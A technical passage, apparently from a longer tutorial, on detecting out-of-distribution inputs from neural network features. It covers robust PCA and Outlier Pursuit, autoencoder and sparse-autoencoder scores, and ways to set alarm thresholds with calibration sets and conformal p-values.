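The 100 displacements of 30 units form a matrix with one nonzero singular value, 30 × √100 = 300, so leaving them in L adds about 300 to the objective. Moving them to S adds 0.01 times the sum of their absolute values across all inputs and features. If the displacement is along a single feature, the sum is 30 per input, and moving them adds 0.01 × 100 × 30 = 30. If the same displacement is spread evenly over all 100 features, each feature changes by 3, the sum is 300 per input, and moving them adds 300. PCP removes the outliers from the background in the first case. In the second,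 the two options add the same amount, and with slightly more than 1% outliers, leaving them in the background would add less.

This dependence makes sense for images. A person who walks through a scene covers some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged, so the change is sparse in pixel coordinates. The axes of a neural network's feature space can be much less meaningful. If an engineer applies the same rotation to the last layer's feature vectors and the classifier's weights, every logit stays the same, but a displacement that used to affect one feature now affects many. ReLU units make the axes somewhat more meaningful because they act on each feature separately, but an unfamiliar input may well still change hundreds of features at once.

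*Outlier Pursuit* avoids the problem by treating each input as a unit. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, solve

minimise ‖L‖* + λ Σᵢ ‖cᵢ‖ subject to X = L + C,

where cᵢ is the row of C that belongs to input i. (They store inputs as columns, which makes no difference.) Because the penalty adds up the lengths of the rows, most rows become exactly zero, while a nonzero row can have any number of nonzero entries. Rotating the feature space leaves all lengths unchanged, so it doesn't affect the result beyond rotating it too.

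For a share γ of outliers, Xu and colleagues recommend λ = 3/(7√(γn)), which is about 0.043 in the example. The costs of the options are then:

| Direction of the 100 outliers | Leave in L | Move to S (PCP) | Move to C (Outlier Pursuit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single feature | 300 | 30 | 129 |
| Spread evenly over 100 features | 300 | 300 | 129 |

Outlier Pursuit removes them in both cases, although PCP does so by a wider margin when the deviation is confined to one feature.

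### Does the 1% example meet the guarantee?

Xu and colleagues prove that, without noise, Outlier Pursuit finds the exact background and the outliers outside it if

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr).

Here μ measures only how evenly the ordinary inputs are spread along the background directions, so the method needs no condition on individual features. In the 1% example, the left side is 0.0101, while the right side is 0.0074 with r = 10 and the best possible value, μ = 1. The example therefore narrowly fails the condition, which would allow at most 0.74% outliers.

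For Gaussian features μ is larger than 1, because some ordinary inputs lie much further out than others. With 10,000 inputs and ten directions, μ is around 3.5 and the permitted share falls to about 0.2%. The running example also contains noise, which changes the constant from 9/121 to 9/1024 and lowers the permitted share to less than 0.1% even with μ = 1. Meeting that limit wouldn't help much, since the theorem's bound on the error in L would be more than ten times as large as L.

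Xu and colleagues show that no method can succeed without further assumptions once γ reaches 1/(r + 1), or 9.1% for ten directions. For example, if the inputs form eleven equally large groups, each along its own direction, any ten could be the background and the eleventh the outliers.

The 1% example lies between the two limits, so the theory does not predict the outcome. The comparison of objective values suggests that Outlier Pursuit would find the right background, but its list of outliers would be less reliable. With λ = 0.043 and no noise, the conditions for a minimum imply that about 5% of ordinary inputs, those furthest from the centre relative to the spread of the data, also get a nonzero row in C. These rows lie inside the background, so they have little effect on the fitted subspace, but an engineer who deleted every input with a nonzero row would lose five times as many ordinary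 inputs as outliers. Sorting the inputs by their residual from the fitted subspace separates outliers from ordinary inputs much better.

The outliers also shift the mean of the reference set, which serves as the origin, by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 units. If the engineer keeps that mean after correcting the subspace, every ordinary input appears displaced by 0.3 units and scores 0.09 too high. It is better to recompute the mean after removing the outliers.

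### Scoring a new input

The decomposition splits each reference input into a background part and a sparse part, but a deployed test has to score inputs that were not in X. Repeating the whole fit for each new input would be slow, and the input could influence its own background. The simplest solution is to keep the fitted subspace and compute the ordinary residual, as with PCA. This is enough after Outlier Pursuit, which treats each deviation as a whole.

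After PCP, the engineer can also split the deviation of a new input into sparse and dense parts. Let the columns of V now be perpendicular unit vectors that span the fitted background, and let o be the origin. With V fixed, solve

minimise ½‖z − o − Va − e‖² + τ‖e‖₁

for the coefficients a and the sparse part e. As in the fitting algorithm, two steps alternate: set a = Vᵀ(z − o − e), then apply soft thresholding with threshold τ to z − o − Va to get e. What is left, d = z − o − Va − e, is the dense remainder. Each of its entries is at most τ in size, because soft thresholding moves any excess into e.

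There are three things to score, and they detect different anomalies. Suppose that the noise in the running example is spread evenly over the features, which gives each a standard deviation of about 0.1, and set τ = 0.4. Compare two displacements of 2 units outside the background, one confined to a single feature and the other spread over all 100 features at 0.2 each:

- **The sparse part.** The concentrated displacement leaves an entry of about 1.6 in e, which is very unusual. The spread-out one leaves e almost empty, because changes of 0.2 rarely reach the threshold.
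- **The dense remainder.** The spread-out displacement raises ‖d‖² from about 0.9 to nearly 4.9. The concentrated one adds at most 0.4² = 0.16, about one standard deviation of the ordinary score.
- **Both.** The minimum value of the expression above combines them. It averages about 0.45 for ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The spread-out displacement adds about 2 and the concentrated one about 0.7, so both stand out, but the concentrated one counts for less.

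The ordinary squared residual would rise by 4 in both cases. It is therefore a good default for detection alone, even when PCP supplied the subspace. Splitting the deviation is worthwhile when the two parts mean different things. If a feature occasionally takes an extreme value on ordinary inputs, scoring only d prevents it from causing false alarms. If anomalies are expected to affect few features, as an object affects few pixels, scoring e ignores diffuse variation and shows which features are responsible.

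### Evidence from images

Most tests of these methods use raw images rather than a model's features. Candès and colleagues apply PCP to surveillance video and photographs of faces. For the video, each frame is one column of the matrix, L is the stationary scene, and S contains the moving objects. For the faces, S contains shadows and reflections. Even in video, the assumptions are only roughly true. Zhao and colleagues point out that people and vehicles occupy connected regions, so the nonzero entries of S are not randomly scattered.

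Another mismatch is that a foreground object hides the background instead of adding to it. If a grey car passes in front of an equally grey wall, X − L is zero at those pixels, although the car is there. *Robust Principal Component Completion* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind ViM) models this directly. In its formulation, each block of data, such as a pixel with its three colour values, belongs to either the background or the foreground, and the background is fitted only to background blocks.

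Finding the best assignment is intractable, so the method estimates a probability for each block. It adds artificial Gaussian noise of variance σ to the data and assumes that each block comes from either a low-rank or a sparse source. As σ approaches zero, each probability approaches 0 or 1, so no threshold is needed afterwards. In 30 synthetic settings, with 2% to 10% of the blocks replaced and 20 runs per setting, the method identified the replaced blocks perfectly in all but a few runs.

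On four colour videos, the new method had F1 scores between 0.58 and 0.72, while PCP scored between 0.17 and 0.25. F1 combines the share of flagged pixels that are foreground with the share of foreground pixels that are flagged. On four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel, the new method scored between 0.47 and 0.73, and PCP between 0.10 and 0.44.

These comparisons probably overstate the new method's advantage. PCP's scores are averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1, including very poor ones, whereas Wang and colleagues chose the new method's σ by its F1 and related scores on the test data. For the hyperspectral images, the best σ varied from 0.004 to 0.03, and a value far too small would label everything as foreground. They acknowledge that σ resembles a threshold set in advance and that older methods may do as well at their best threshold. They also report that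 the method does not yet restore the background satisfactorily, and a residual test needs that background to score new inputs.

Replacement may describe a fully corrupted input better than addition, since nothing of an ordinary input remains in it. But neither model is clearly justified when an unfamiliar object appears in part of a photograph, because its effect passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the feature vector.

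Other researchers have replaced the algorithm's steps with trained networks, an approach called *unrolling*. In *RPCANet++*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2025) turn each iteration into a stage of a larger network. Convolutional layers replace singular-value thresholding and soft thresholding, so the network needs no singular value decompositions and learns its settings from data. They designed it to find small targets in infrared images, blood vessels in medical images and surface defects.

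The network would be hard to use in a residual test because it learns from images with marked objects, while a residual test should work without examples of the anomalies. Convolutions also rely on neighbouring pixels being related, and the entries of a feature vector generally have no such order. Wu and colleagues also warn that the foreground is not always sparse. In some standard image collections it covers more than 20% of the picture on average, and classical decomposition then works poorly.

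### A decomposition of learned features

*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) applies the idea to classifier features, but for a different kind of contamination. The training images are ordinary, but many have the wrong label. A network trained on such labels forms less distinct feature clusters, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to separate.

For each training batch of 64 images, NOODLE finds the K directions that best describe the feature vectors, where K is usually the number of classes. It splits each vector into its projection onto these directions and a residual, then adds the summed lengths of the residuals to the training loss. Outlier Pursuit uses the same penalty, but with the nuclear norm instead of a fixed number of directions. The network therefore learns features with small residuals for most images, though a few may keep large ones. A second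 component, loss correction, compensates for wrong labels, for example by estimating how often each class is mistaken for another.

NOODLE stores the projected and normalised features of the training images. Its final OOD score is either the distance from a new input's normalised feature vector to its nearest neighbours among these features or a Mahalanobis distance, rather than a residual.

Al Azad and Ibrahim trained a DenseNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and used six other image sets as OOD data. The table gives the average FPR95, the percentage of OOD images missed. The middle column shows results for loss correction with transition matrices and a nearest-neighbour score, and the right column shows results for the best version of NOODLE.

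| Training labels | Loss correction alone | NOODLE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| 10% randomly wrong | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| 30% randomly wrong | 23.9 | 19.6 |
| 50% randomly wrong | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Human labels, about 40% wrong | 36.3 | 27.9 |

The last row directly tests the low-rank step, because both columns use the same loss correction and score. Adding the step reduced misses by 8.4 percentage points. The improvement with clean labels suggests that compact features help even without label noise.

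The results vary widely between datasets. With human labels for CIFAR-100, NOODLE missed 37% of OOD images on average, compared with 43% for a plain nearest-neighbour score. On one set of scene photographs it reduced the misses from 28% to 2%, but on house numbers it increased them from 11% to 45%.

The published results also contain an inconsistency. For the human labels in the last row of the table, the main results give symmetric cross-entropy, another loss correction, an FPR95 of 34.5% without the low-rank step. The detailed results for the same test give 25.6%, which would be better than NOODLE's 27.9%. The tables report no variation between training runs, so it is hard to judge how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

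Even if the study's results are correct, they provide little evidence about the broken camera problem. Its reference set contains no corrupted inputs, and its method requires retraining the model, which someone building a test for a deployed model usually can't do. None of the experiments described here fits PCP or Outlier Pursuit to the features of an already trained model and compares the resulting residual test with one based on PCA.

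An engineer can make a first comparison of PCA and Outlier Pursuit without any OOD data by fitting both to the same reference set with the same number of directions. If the columns of V₁ and V₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two backgrounds, the smallest singular value of V₁ᵀV₂ is the cosine of the largest angle between the backgrounds. A value close to 1 means that the backgrounds nearly coincide and PCA is sufficient. In the 1% example it would be close to 0, because PCA's background contains the outliers' direction, which is perpendicular to all ten genuine ones. The reference inputs that extend furthest along the direction in which the backgrounds differ most are then worth inspecting, since they may come from a broken camera or from a rare class that belongs in the background.

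## Fitting the background with autoencoders and sparse dictionaries

PCA and Outlier Pursuit both fit one flat subspace, which is too crude when ordinary inputs fall into groups that vary in different ways. Suppose that, apart from noise, half of the ordinary inputs in the running example vary only along the first five wide directions and the other half only along the last five. PCA needs all ten directions to cover both groups, so an input that lies 3 units out along one direction from each group has an ordinary residual, although no ordinary input resembles it. Its score would rise by 3² = 9 if we measured the residual from the nearer of two five-dimensional subspaces, one for each group.

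No linear fit can avoid this. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues point out in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) that any linear map that reproduces each group's inputs also reproduces every sum of those inputs. They call the resulting misses *join blindness*, where the join is the smallest subspace that contains all the groups. Fitting a separate subspace to each class solves the problem if the groups match known classes. An autoencoder can in principle learn the groups without labels.

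### The linear autoencoder is PCA

An autoencoder consists of two functions that are trained together. The encoder f turns a feature vector z into a shorter list of k numbers, the *code*, and the decoder g turns the code back into a vector of the original length. Training minimises the average *reconstruction error*

s = ‖z − g(f(z))‖²

over the reference set. This is the residual score with g(f(z)) in place of the projection Pz.

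If f and g are linear and the features are centred, the reconstruction multiplies z by a matrix of rank at most k. The PCA projection has the smallest total squared error of any such matrix, so training that reaches the minimum gives the same residual as PCA. Bouman and Heskes (2025) give the algebra in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. If the columns of V are the first k principal directions, the encoder's weights at this minimum are VC and the decoder's are C⁻¹Vᵀ, for some invertible matrix C. Their product is VCC⁻¹Vᵀ = VVᵀ, so C affects the code but not the residual.

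A linear autoencoder is a slower way to fit PCA. The benefit over PCA comes from nonlinear layers, which let the background bend or branch into separate pieces.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can have small errors

Training lowers the reconstruction error on the reference inputs but does nothing to keep it high elsewhere. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) uses the term *outlier reconstruction* for low errors in regions outside the training data.

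One reason an autoencoder can miss out-of-distribution inputs is that it extrapolates. A PCA background extends without limit, and an autoencoder with ReLU units often does too, because such networks are linear far from the data. In the simplest case that Bouman and Heskes describe, ordinary points lie along part of a diagonal line, and the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs points arbitrarily far along it. Sigmoid units extrapolate less because they level off for large inputs, but in a test with two clusters, an autoencoder that used them still had low error in a strip between the clusters.

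Bouman and Heskes also looked for failures in a convolutional autoencoder that was trained on handwritten digits and encoded each image as two numbers. They decoded points across the code space and measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed the resulting images. When it was trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, one decoded image that resembled none of them had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. When it was trained on 0 and 1, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on any training image was 1.61.

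These images came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often real anomalies would go undetected. The failure depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and it sometimes disappeared after one pass through the data and returned after the next. That makes the failure hard to rule out with a few test anomalies. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the code space for such images before relying on an autoencoder, using gradient-based optimisation if the code is too long for a grid.

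Yamaç and colleagues found failures on images that nobody had constructed to fool the detector. They trained autoencoders on clean, high-quality photographs and tested whether the reconstruction error separated these from degraded ones. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent:

| Degradation (number of settings) | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Push and pull |
|---|---|---|---|
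| Added noise (1) | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Blur (7) | 56.8 | 13.3 | 88.9 |
| Rain (5) | 44.0 | 79.1 | 94.6 |
| Underwater (3) | 29.5 | 44.9 | 96.7 |
| All (16) | 50.4 | 45.2 | 92.9 |

Overall, the plain autoencoder was no better than chance. It reconstructed clean and strongly blurred images almost equally well, so it had learned something close to copying. The variational autoencoder, which keeps its codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution, had only about one ninth as much squared error on the most strongly blurred images as on clean ones. Blurring removes most of the fine detail, which is the hardest part of a photograph to reconstruct. The AUROC was 13.3%, meaning that the blurred image usually scored as more ordinary than the clean one.

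The last column shows results for a remedy by the same group. During training, they add a perturbation to an ordinary input and penalise the autoencoder if its reconstruction is far from the original or too close to the perturbed version. The training perturbations included blur and noise, so the rain and underwater results are better evidence that the method works on unfamiliar degradations. The gain was much smaller on a standard CIFAR-10 test, where one class is ordinary and the other nine are anomalies. The method scored 71.3%, against 69.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The paper's guarantee also covers only the neighbourhoods that the perturbations sample.

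A code that is too short causes the opposite problem. The autoencoder drops directions along which only some groups vary, so ordinary inputs in those groups get large errors. With the digits 4, 5 and 7 as the ordinary classes, Yamaç and colleagues raised the AUROC from 86.6% to 89.3% by lengthening the code from two numbers to nine.

These tests all used raw data, such as images, but older evidence suggests that a nonlinear fit can also help with feature vectors. *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (Zisselman and Tamar, 2020) starts from the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance and trains a nonlinear correction to it, initially zero. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with ImageNet pictures as OOD inputs, the correction lowered the FPR95 from 43.3% to 22.5%. Because the score is a probability density, it can also flag points that lie on the background but far from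 the data, which reconstruction error may miss.

### Robust autoencoders

An autoencoder fitted to a contaminated reference set can also learn to reconstruct the contamination. Zhou and Paffenroth (2017) addressed this with a *robust deep autoencoder*, which borrows the split X = L + S from principal component pursuit:

minimise ‖L − g(f(L))‖ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to X = L + S.

The algorithm alternates between training the autoencoder on L = X − S with S fixed and updating S by applying soft thresholding to X − g(f(L)). A second version penalises the lengths of whole rows, as Outlier Pursuit does, and suits corrupted inputs such as those from the broken camera.

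This objective has no equivalent of the nuclear norm, which penalized leaving the broken camera's direction in L. Only the network's limited capacity keeps outliers out of the background. If the autoencoder is flexible enough to reconstruct the outliers too, S = 0 makes both terms zero and the outliers stay in the background. If λ is too small, ordinary variation ends up in S instead. The problem is also not convex, so the recovery theorems for the linear methods don't apply.

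### Top-k sparse autoencoders

The encoder of a *top-k sparse autoencoder* maps the feature vector to a longer code, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder is a matrix D whose columns form a dictionary, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the k columns for the entries that were kept. For any fixed choice of k columns, the reconstructions lie in a subspace of at most k dimensions, so the background is a union of many such subspaces. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses 7,680 columns with k = 128 for feature vectors of 768 numbers. This allows more than 10²⁸⁰ choices of k columns, though the encoder will use only a tiny fraction of them.

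Such a union excludes some inputs that PCA accepts. Suppose the dictionary consists of the ten wide directions in the example with two groups, and k = 5. An input 3 units out along all ten directions can use only five of them, so the other five each add 3² = 9 to its score, for a total of 45. The ten-dimensional PCA background would leave no extra residual for this input. But the input from the start of this section, 3 units out along one direction from each group, needs only two columns, so the dictionary leaves no extra residual for it either. That input is unusual only because those two entries are never active together in ordinary inputs.

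A sparse autoencoder offers two signals, the reconstruction error and the pattern of active entries. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, treats them as separate families of methods. The first is based on the assumption that anomalies are reconstructed badly, and the second on the assumption that they need many active entries. With a top-k encoder, the number of active entries cannot exceed k, so the second signal has to come from which entries are active and how strongly.

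### Scoring the code

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) presents SAID, a method that trains one top-k sparse autoencoder for each of four layers of an ImageNet classifier (layers 4, 7, 10 and 13 of a ViT-B/16, or 10, 22, 40 and 49 of a ResNet-50). For each class and layer, SAID stores the mean code of the training images. It scores a new input by the cosine similarity between the input's code and the mean code of its predicted class, averaged over the four layers, and flags the input if the score is too low.

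On the ViT, SAID had an average AUROC of 92.4% over eight OOD datasets with new content, compared with 89.3% for ViM, and its FPR95 was 26.4%, compared with 36.0% for ViM. On the ResNet-50, SAID had a slightly higher AUROC (89.6% against 89.3%), but ViM had a lower FPR95 (29.3% against 30.5%).

Much of SAID's advantage on the ViT came from three of the eight datasets, which are easy because their images (handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and medical scans) look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Without those datasets, SAID averages 88.9% on the ViT and ViM averages 87.2%, and the two are level on the ResNet-50.

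The additional layers also helped SAID, which did better on every dataset with four layers than with the last one alone. But a nearest-neighbour score improved on average too, even when it used raw features instead of sparse codes. SAID still had the higher AUROC. A score related to Mahalanobis distance sometimes got worse with more layers, much as Wang and colleagues had found with Mahalanobis distance.

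Oh and colleagues use only the last layer's summary vector. They call the mean code of a class its *class activation profile* and keep the 15% of entries with the highest means. For a new input, they take the same entries from its code, divide both lists by their sums to get proportions P (input) and Q (profile), and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ),

which is zero when the proportions are equal. With three entries and a profile of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an input with proportions (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) scores 0.006, while one with equal proportions scores 0.24.

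The score is based on the observation that OOD inputs partly activate the main entries of their predicted class, but more weakly and more evenly than ordinary inputs do. Dividing by the sums removes the difference in strength, leaving only the difference in evenness. The score would therefore miss an OOD input that activated the entries in the same proportions as an ordinary input but at half the strength.

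The five photograph datasets in SAID's evaluation are the same ones that Oh and colleagues use, also with a ViT-B/16. Averaging the published results for each dataset gives a rough comparison, in per cent:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | 47.0 | 86.5 |
| Class activation profiles | 41.0 | 87.3 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis distance | 39.5 | 88.7 |
| SAID | 38.8 | 88.9 |

The first three rows come from Oh and colleagues. The last comes from Karmacharya and colleagues, whose ViM figures are close to those in the table. Class activation profiles clearly beat ViM but not the normalised Mahalanobis distance, which needs no dictionary. SAID's lead over that distance is too small to be meaningful when the two results come from different papers.

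Results on other models and data are also mixed. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, class activation profiles had an FPR95 of 45.4%, worse than ViM's 40.2%. On a Swin transformer, the paper's main text reports 44.0% for class activation profiles and 41.4% for a method related to Mahalanobis distance, but the appendix reverses their order, with 43.6% for class activation profiles and 43.9% for the other method.

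The best way to compare codes differed between the two papers. Cosine similarity was best overall for SAID, but it raised the FPR95 of class activation profiles from 41.0% to 57.5%. The papers used different dictionaries, values of k and layers, so an engineer would have to retest the comparison method for each new dictionary.

### Scoring the reconstruction error

Both methods use the decoder only during training and then score the code, so neither is a residual test. They ignore the part of the feature vector that the dictionary does not reconstruct. A code score and a reconstruction error could therefore complement each other, as Hotelling's T² and the squared prediction error do in a control chart.

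Using a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score is not a new idea. *Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) applied it to network traffic, though to the raw measurements and not to a model's features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, include it in a score for the internal features of language models:

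‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here x is the feature vector, z is its code, s is the median squared error on the training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate entry i. The second term adds weight for rare entries. An entry active on 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, and one active on half of them has a weight of zero. These autoencoders penalise the sum of the code's entries instead of fixing k, so the number of active entries can grow.

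Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model on simple stories without typing errors, so that text with such errors would certainly be unfamiliar. They then added one error each to some of the words. With errors in 20% of words, the score had an AUROC of 81.5%, compared with 76.2% for Mahalanobis distance. With errors in 80% of words, the AUROCs were 99.9% and 98.2%.

The published averages suggest that the reconstruction error contributed little to the combined score. The first term is defined to be 1 for a training example with the median error, whereas the average score was 527.9 on clean text and 568.7 on text with errors in half the words. Unless some reconstruction errors were enormous, nearly all of the score comes from the second term, so the experiment is mainly further evidence for scoring the code.

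Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder for SAID or class activation profiles can compute its reconstruction error with little extra computation and compare it with the PCA residual on the same inputs. A large k should make the error less useful, since enough independent columns can reconstruct any vector.

### Choosing a background

The size of the reference set is the first constraint on the choice of background. For 768 features, a PCA background with 512 directions has about 390,000 parameters, while the dictionary and encoder of Oh and colleagues have about 12 million and were trained on 1.28 million images. With a few thousand reference inputs, a linear background is the safer choice. Measuring an autoencoder's error on separate ordinary inputs would show whether it had memorised the reference set.

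Contamination is a reason to clean the reference set before choosing a background more flexible than PCA. The engineer can find outliers by comparing PCA with Outlier Pursuit, remove them, and then fit any type of background to the rest. An enlarged dictionary probably needs this cleaning more than PCA does, because its extra columns can fit a small group of outliers. Robust autoencoders are an option when cleaning isn't feasible, but it is hard to tell whether they have worked.

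Computing time can be a minor constraint. Oh and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder in about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card. But SAID needs four graphics cards, and Karmacharya and colleagues list the computing resources needed to train it among its limitations.

The linear background has a clearer advantage when it comes to refitting. An engineer can update PCA by adding the new inputs to the running totals used to compute the mean and covariance matrix, then recomputing the eigenvectors. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained again, and Suresh and colleagues note that different starting weights produce different dictionary entries from the same data, so the engineer also has to recompute the stored class means and the threshold.

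A PCA residual on normalised features is therefore a sensible default, with normalised Mahalanobis distance as a second baseline if class labels are available. A nonlinear background is worth the extra work only if it detects OOD inputs that both of these miss.

Sparse autoencoders are already available for some language models, so there is no need to train one. But whoever trained a published autoencoder also chose its reference set. The one that Suresh and colleagues use for Llama 3.1 8B was trained on chat conversations. If a hospital used it to monitor the same model on medical records, the test might flag every record as unusual.

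## Setting the alarm threshold

Choosing the best trade-off between false alarms and misses requires examples of future OOD inputs, which engineers rarely have. But *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that ordinary inputs are enough to fix the false alarm rate. The engineer picks a tolerable rate, such as 5%, and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of ordinary inputs exceed. Scores from the reference set are too small to use for this.

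### Why the reference set's residuals are too small

PCA picks the directions that leave the smallest total residual on the reference inputs, so the background fits some of their noise as well as their real structure. New inputs have different noise, so their residuals are larger on average. In the running example with n reference inputs, the average score is about 0.90 × (1 − 11/n) on the reference set and 0.90 × (1 + 11/n) on new ordinary inputs, where 11 counts the ten fitted directions and the fitted mean. A threshold that 5% of the reference inputs exceed flags about 13% of new ordinary inputs when n is 300, 7% when n is 1,000, and 5.2% when n is 10,000. An autoencoder has many more parameters, so the gap between reference and new inputs can be much larger.

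Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000) report in *Standardized Q-statistic for improved sensitivity in the monitoring of residuals in MSPC* that factory engineers had to set limits at the 99.9% level to avoid too many false alarms. Limits at 99% were sufficient once each production run's residual was computed from a background fitted to all the other runs. This leave-one-out method suits small reference sets because it uses every input both to fit the background and to set the threshold.

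For a neural network, leaving an input out of the background may not be enough, because the network may have been trained on it. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) compared thresholds meant to flag 10% of ordinary inputs across 96 combinations of models and datasets. Thresholds based on training inputs flagged 19.4% on average, while those based on held-out inputs flagged 10.0%. The score was a nearest-neighbour distance, not a residual, computed on features rescaled with statistics from the training inputs. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift between training and test data, but overfitting seems a more likely cause for collections such as CIFAR-10, whose training and test images have the same origin.

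The remedy is a calibration set that was not used to train the model or fit the background. Inputs should appear in it as often as they do in use, so *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) sets it aside before removing duplicates from the reference data. Calibration also has to come last. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires the model to be fixed before calibration, and the layer, the normalisation and the number of directions k must be fixed too. An engineer who tries several values of k on the calibration set and keeps the best needs a fresh set for the threshold.

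### Quantiles and chi-squared limits

The simplest threshold is an empirical quantile of the n calibration scores. A new ordinary input's score is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it exceeds the j-th largest with probability j/(n + 1). With 100 calibration inputs, the fifth-largest score gives a false alarm rate of 5/101, or just under 5%, while the plain 95th percentile is the sixth-largest score and gives 5.9%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the difference shrinks to 0.1 percentage points. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the plain quantile and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

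A parametric limit assumes a shape for the distribution of scores. In the running example, the score divided by 0.01 is a sum of 90 squared standard Gaussian variables, which follows a chi-squared distribution with 90 degrees of freedom. Five per cent of its values exceed 113.1 and one per cent exceed 124.1. Multiplying these values by 0.01 gives thresholds of 1.13 for a 5% false alarm rate and 1.24 for a 1% rate. The stricter threshold still detects a displacement of 2 units almost every time, but its detection rate for a displacement of 0.3 units falls from 17% to 5%.

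In real features, the directions outside the background have unequal variances. Let V be the covariance matrix of the residuals, and let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be the sums of its eigenvalues, their squares and their cubes. A common approximation is a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom multiplied by g, where

g = θ₂/θ₁  and  h = θ₁²/θ₂.

SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure*, the documentation of a process-monitoring tool, estimates g and h from the mean m and variance v of the scores, as g = v/(2m) and h = 2m²/v. It splits the error rate α equally between a lower and an upper limit, so using only the upper limit with α = 5% gives a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

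The approximation of Jackson and Mudholkar also uses θ₃:

t = θ₁ [1 − θ₂h₀(1 − h₀)/θ₁² + z√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁]^(1/h₀),  with h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²).

Here t is the threshold and z is the standard normal quantile, which is 1.645 for a 5% rate and takes a minus sign if h₀ is negative. For the running example, the formula again gives 1.13 and 1.24.

Suppose instead that ten of the ninety narrow directions have variance 0.05 and the other eighty have 0.005. The average score is still 0.90, but a threshold of 1.13 now flags about 15% of ordinary inputs. Flagging only 1% requires a threshold of about 1.57. The scaled chi-squared distribution gives 1.53, which flags about 1.4%, and Jackson and Mudholkar's formula gives 1.59, which flags about 0.9%. Both are good approximations as long as the residuals are roughly Gaussian and V comes from held-out inputs. A network's features may have heavier tails, and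 then the actual false alarm rate can be much higher than intended.

Unequal variances also make small anomalies harder to detect in directions where the residual usually varies little. Westerhuis and colleagues therefore divide each entry of the residual by its usual standard deviation before squaring. In their simulated chemical process, this moved one contaminated run from well below the 95% limit to above it, although one normal run also ended up just above the limit.

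### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn each score into a p-value without assuming any distribution. For an input with score s, and with large scores counting as unusual,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1).

If nine of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as an input's score s, then the input's p-value is p = (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1%. The test flags the input when p is at most the chosen false alarm rate. For a single input, this gives the same decision as using the corrected quantile as a threshold, but p-values also put scores from different tests on a common scale.

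The method assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration inputs and a new ordinary input were equally likely to have come in any order. Calibration frames from ten videos are not exchangeable with a frame from an eleventh, since frames from the same video resemble one another. The assumption also fails when ordinary inputs drift after calibration. Even when it holds, the method guarantees only the false alarm rate and may not detect anything, since a score made of random numbers would also give valid p-values.

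### How many calibration inputs are enough

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected, but a deployed test uses only one. For a target rate α, let ℓ be (n + 1)α rounded down. Given one calibration set, the true false alarm rate is then a draw from a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, a result that Bates and colleagues take from earlier work. The table gives the range that contains the true rate for 90% of calibration sets:

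| Calibration inputs | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% to 8.9% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.84% to 1.17% |

The relative spread is about 1/√(nα), so a 1% threshold needs 10,000 calibration inputs to be stable to within about a tenth of its value, and a 0.1% threshold needs 100,000. With fewer inputs, a parametric limit is steadier because it uses the mean and variance of all the scores. With 100 calibration inputs in the running example, a scaled chi-squared limit with a 1% target gives a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.3% if the Gaussian assumption holds.

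Published results can hide how much the false alarm rate varies between calibration sets. *Defining Operational Conditions* reports false alarm rates between 0.63% and 1.10% for a 1% target, using 250 to 2,500 calibration records and 20 repetitions. These are probably averages over the repetitions, since individual sets of 250 records would give rates from about 0.1% to 1.9%.

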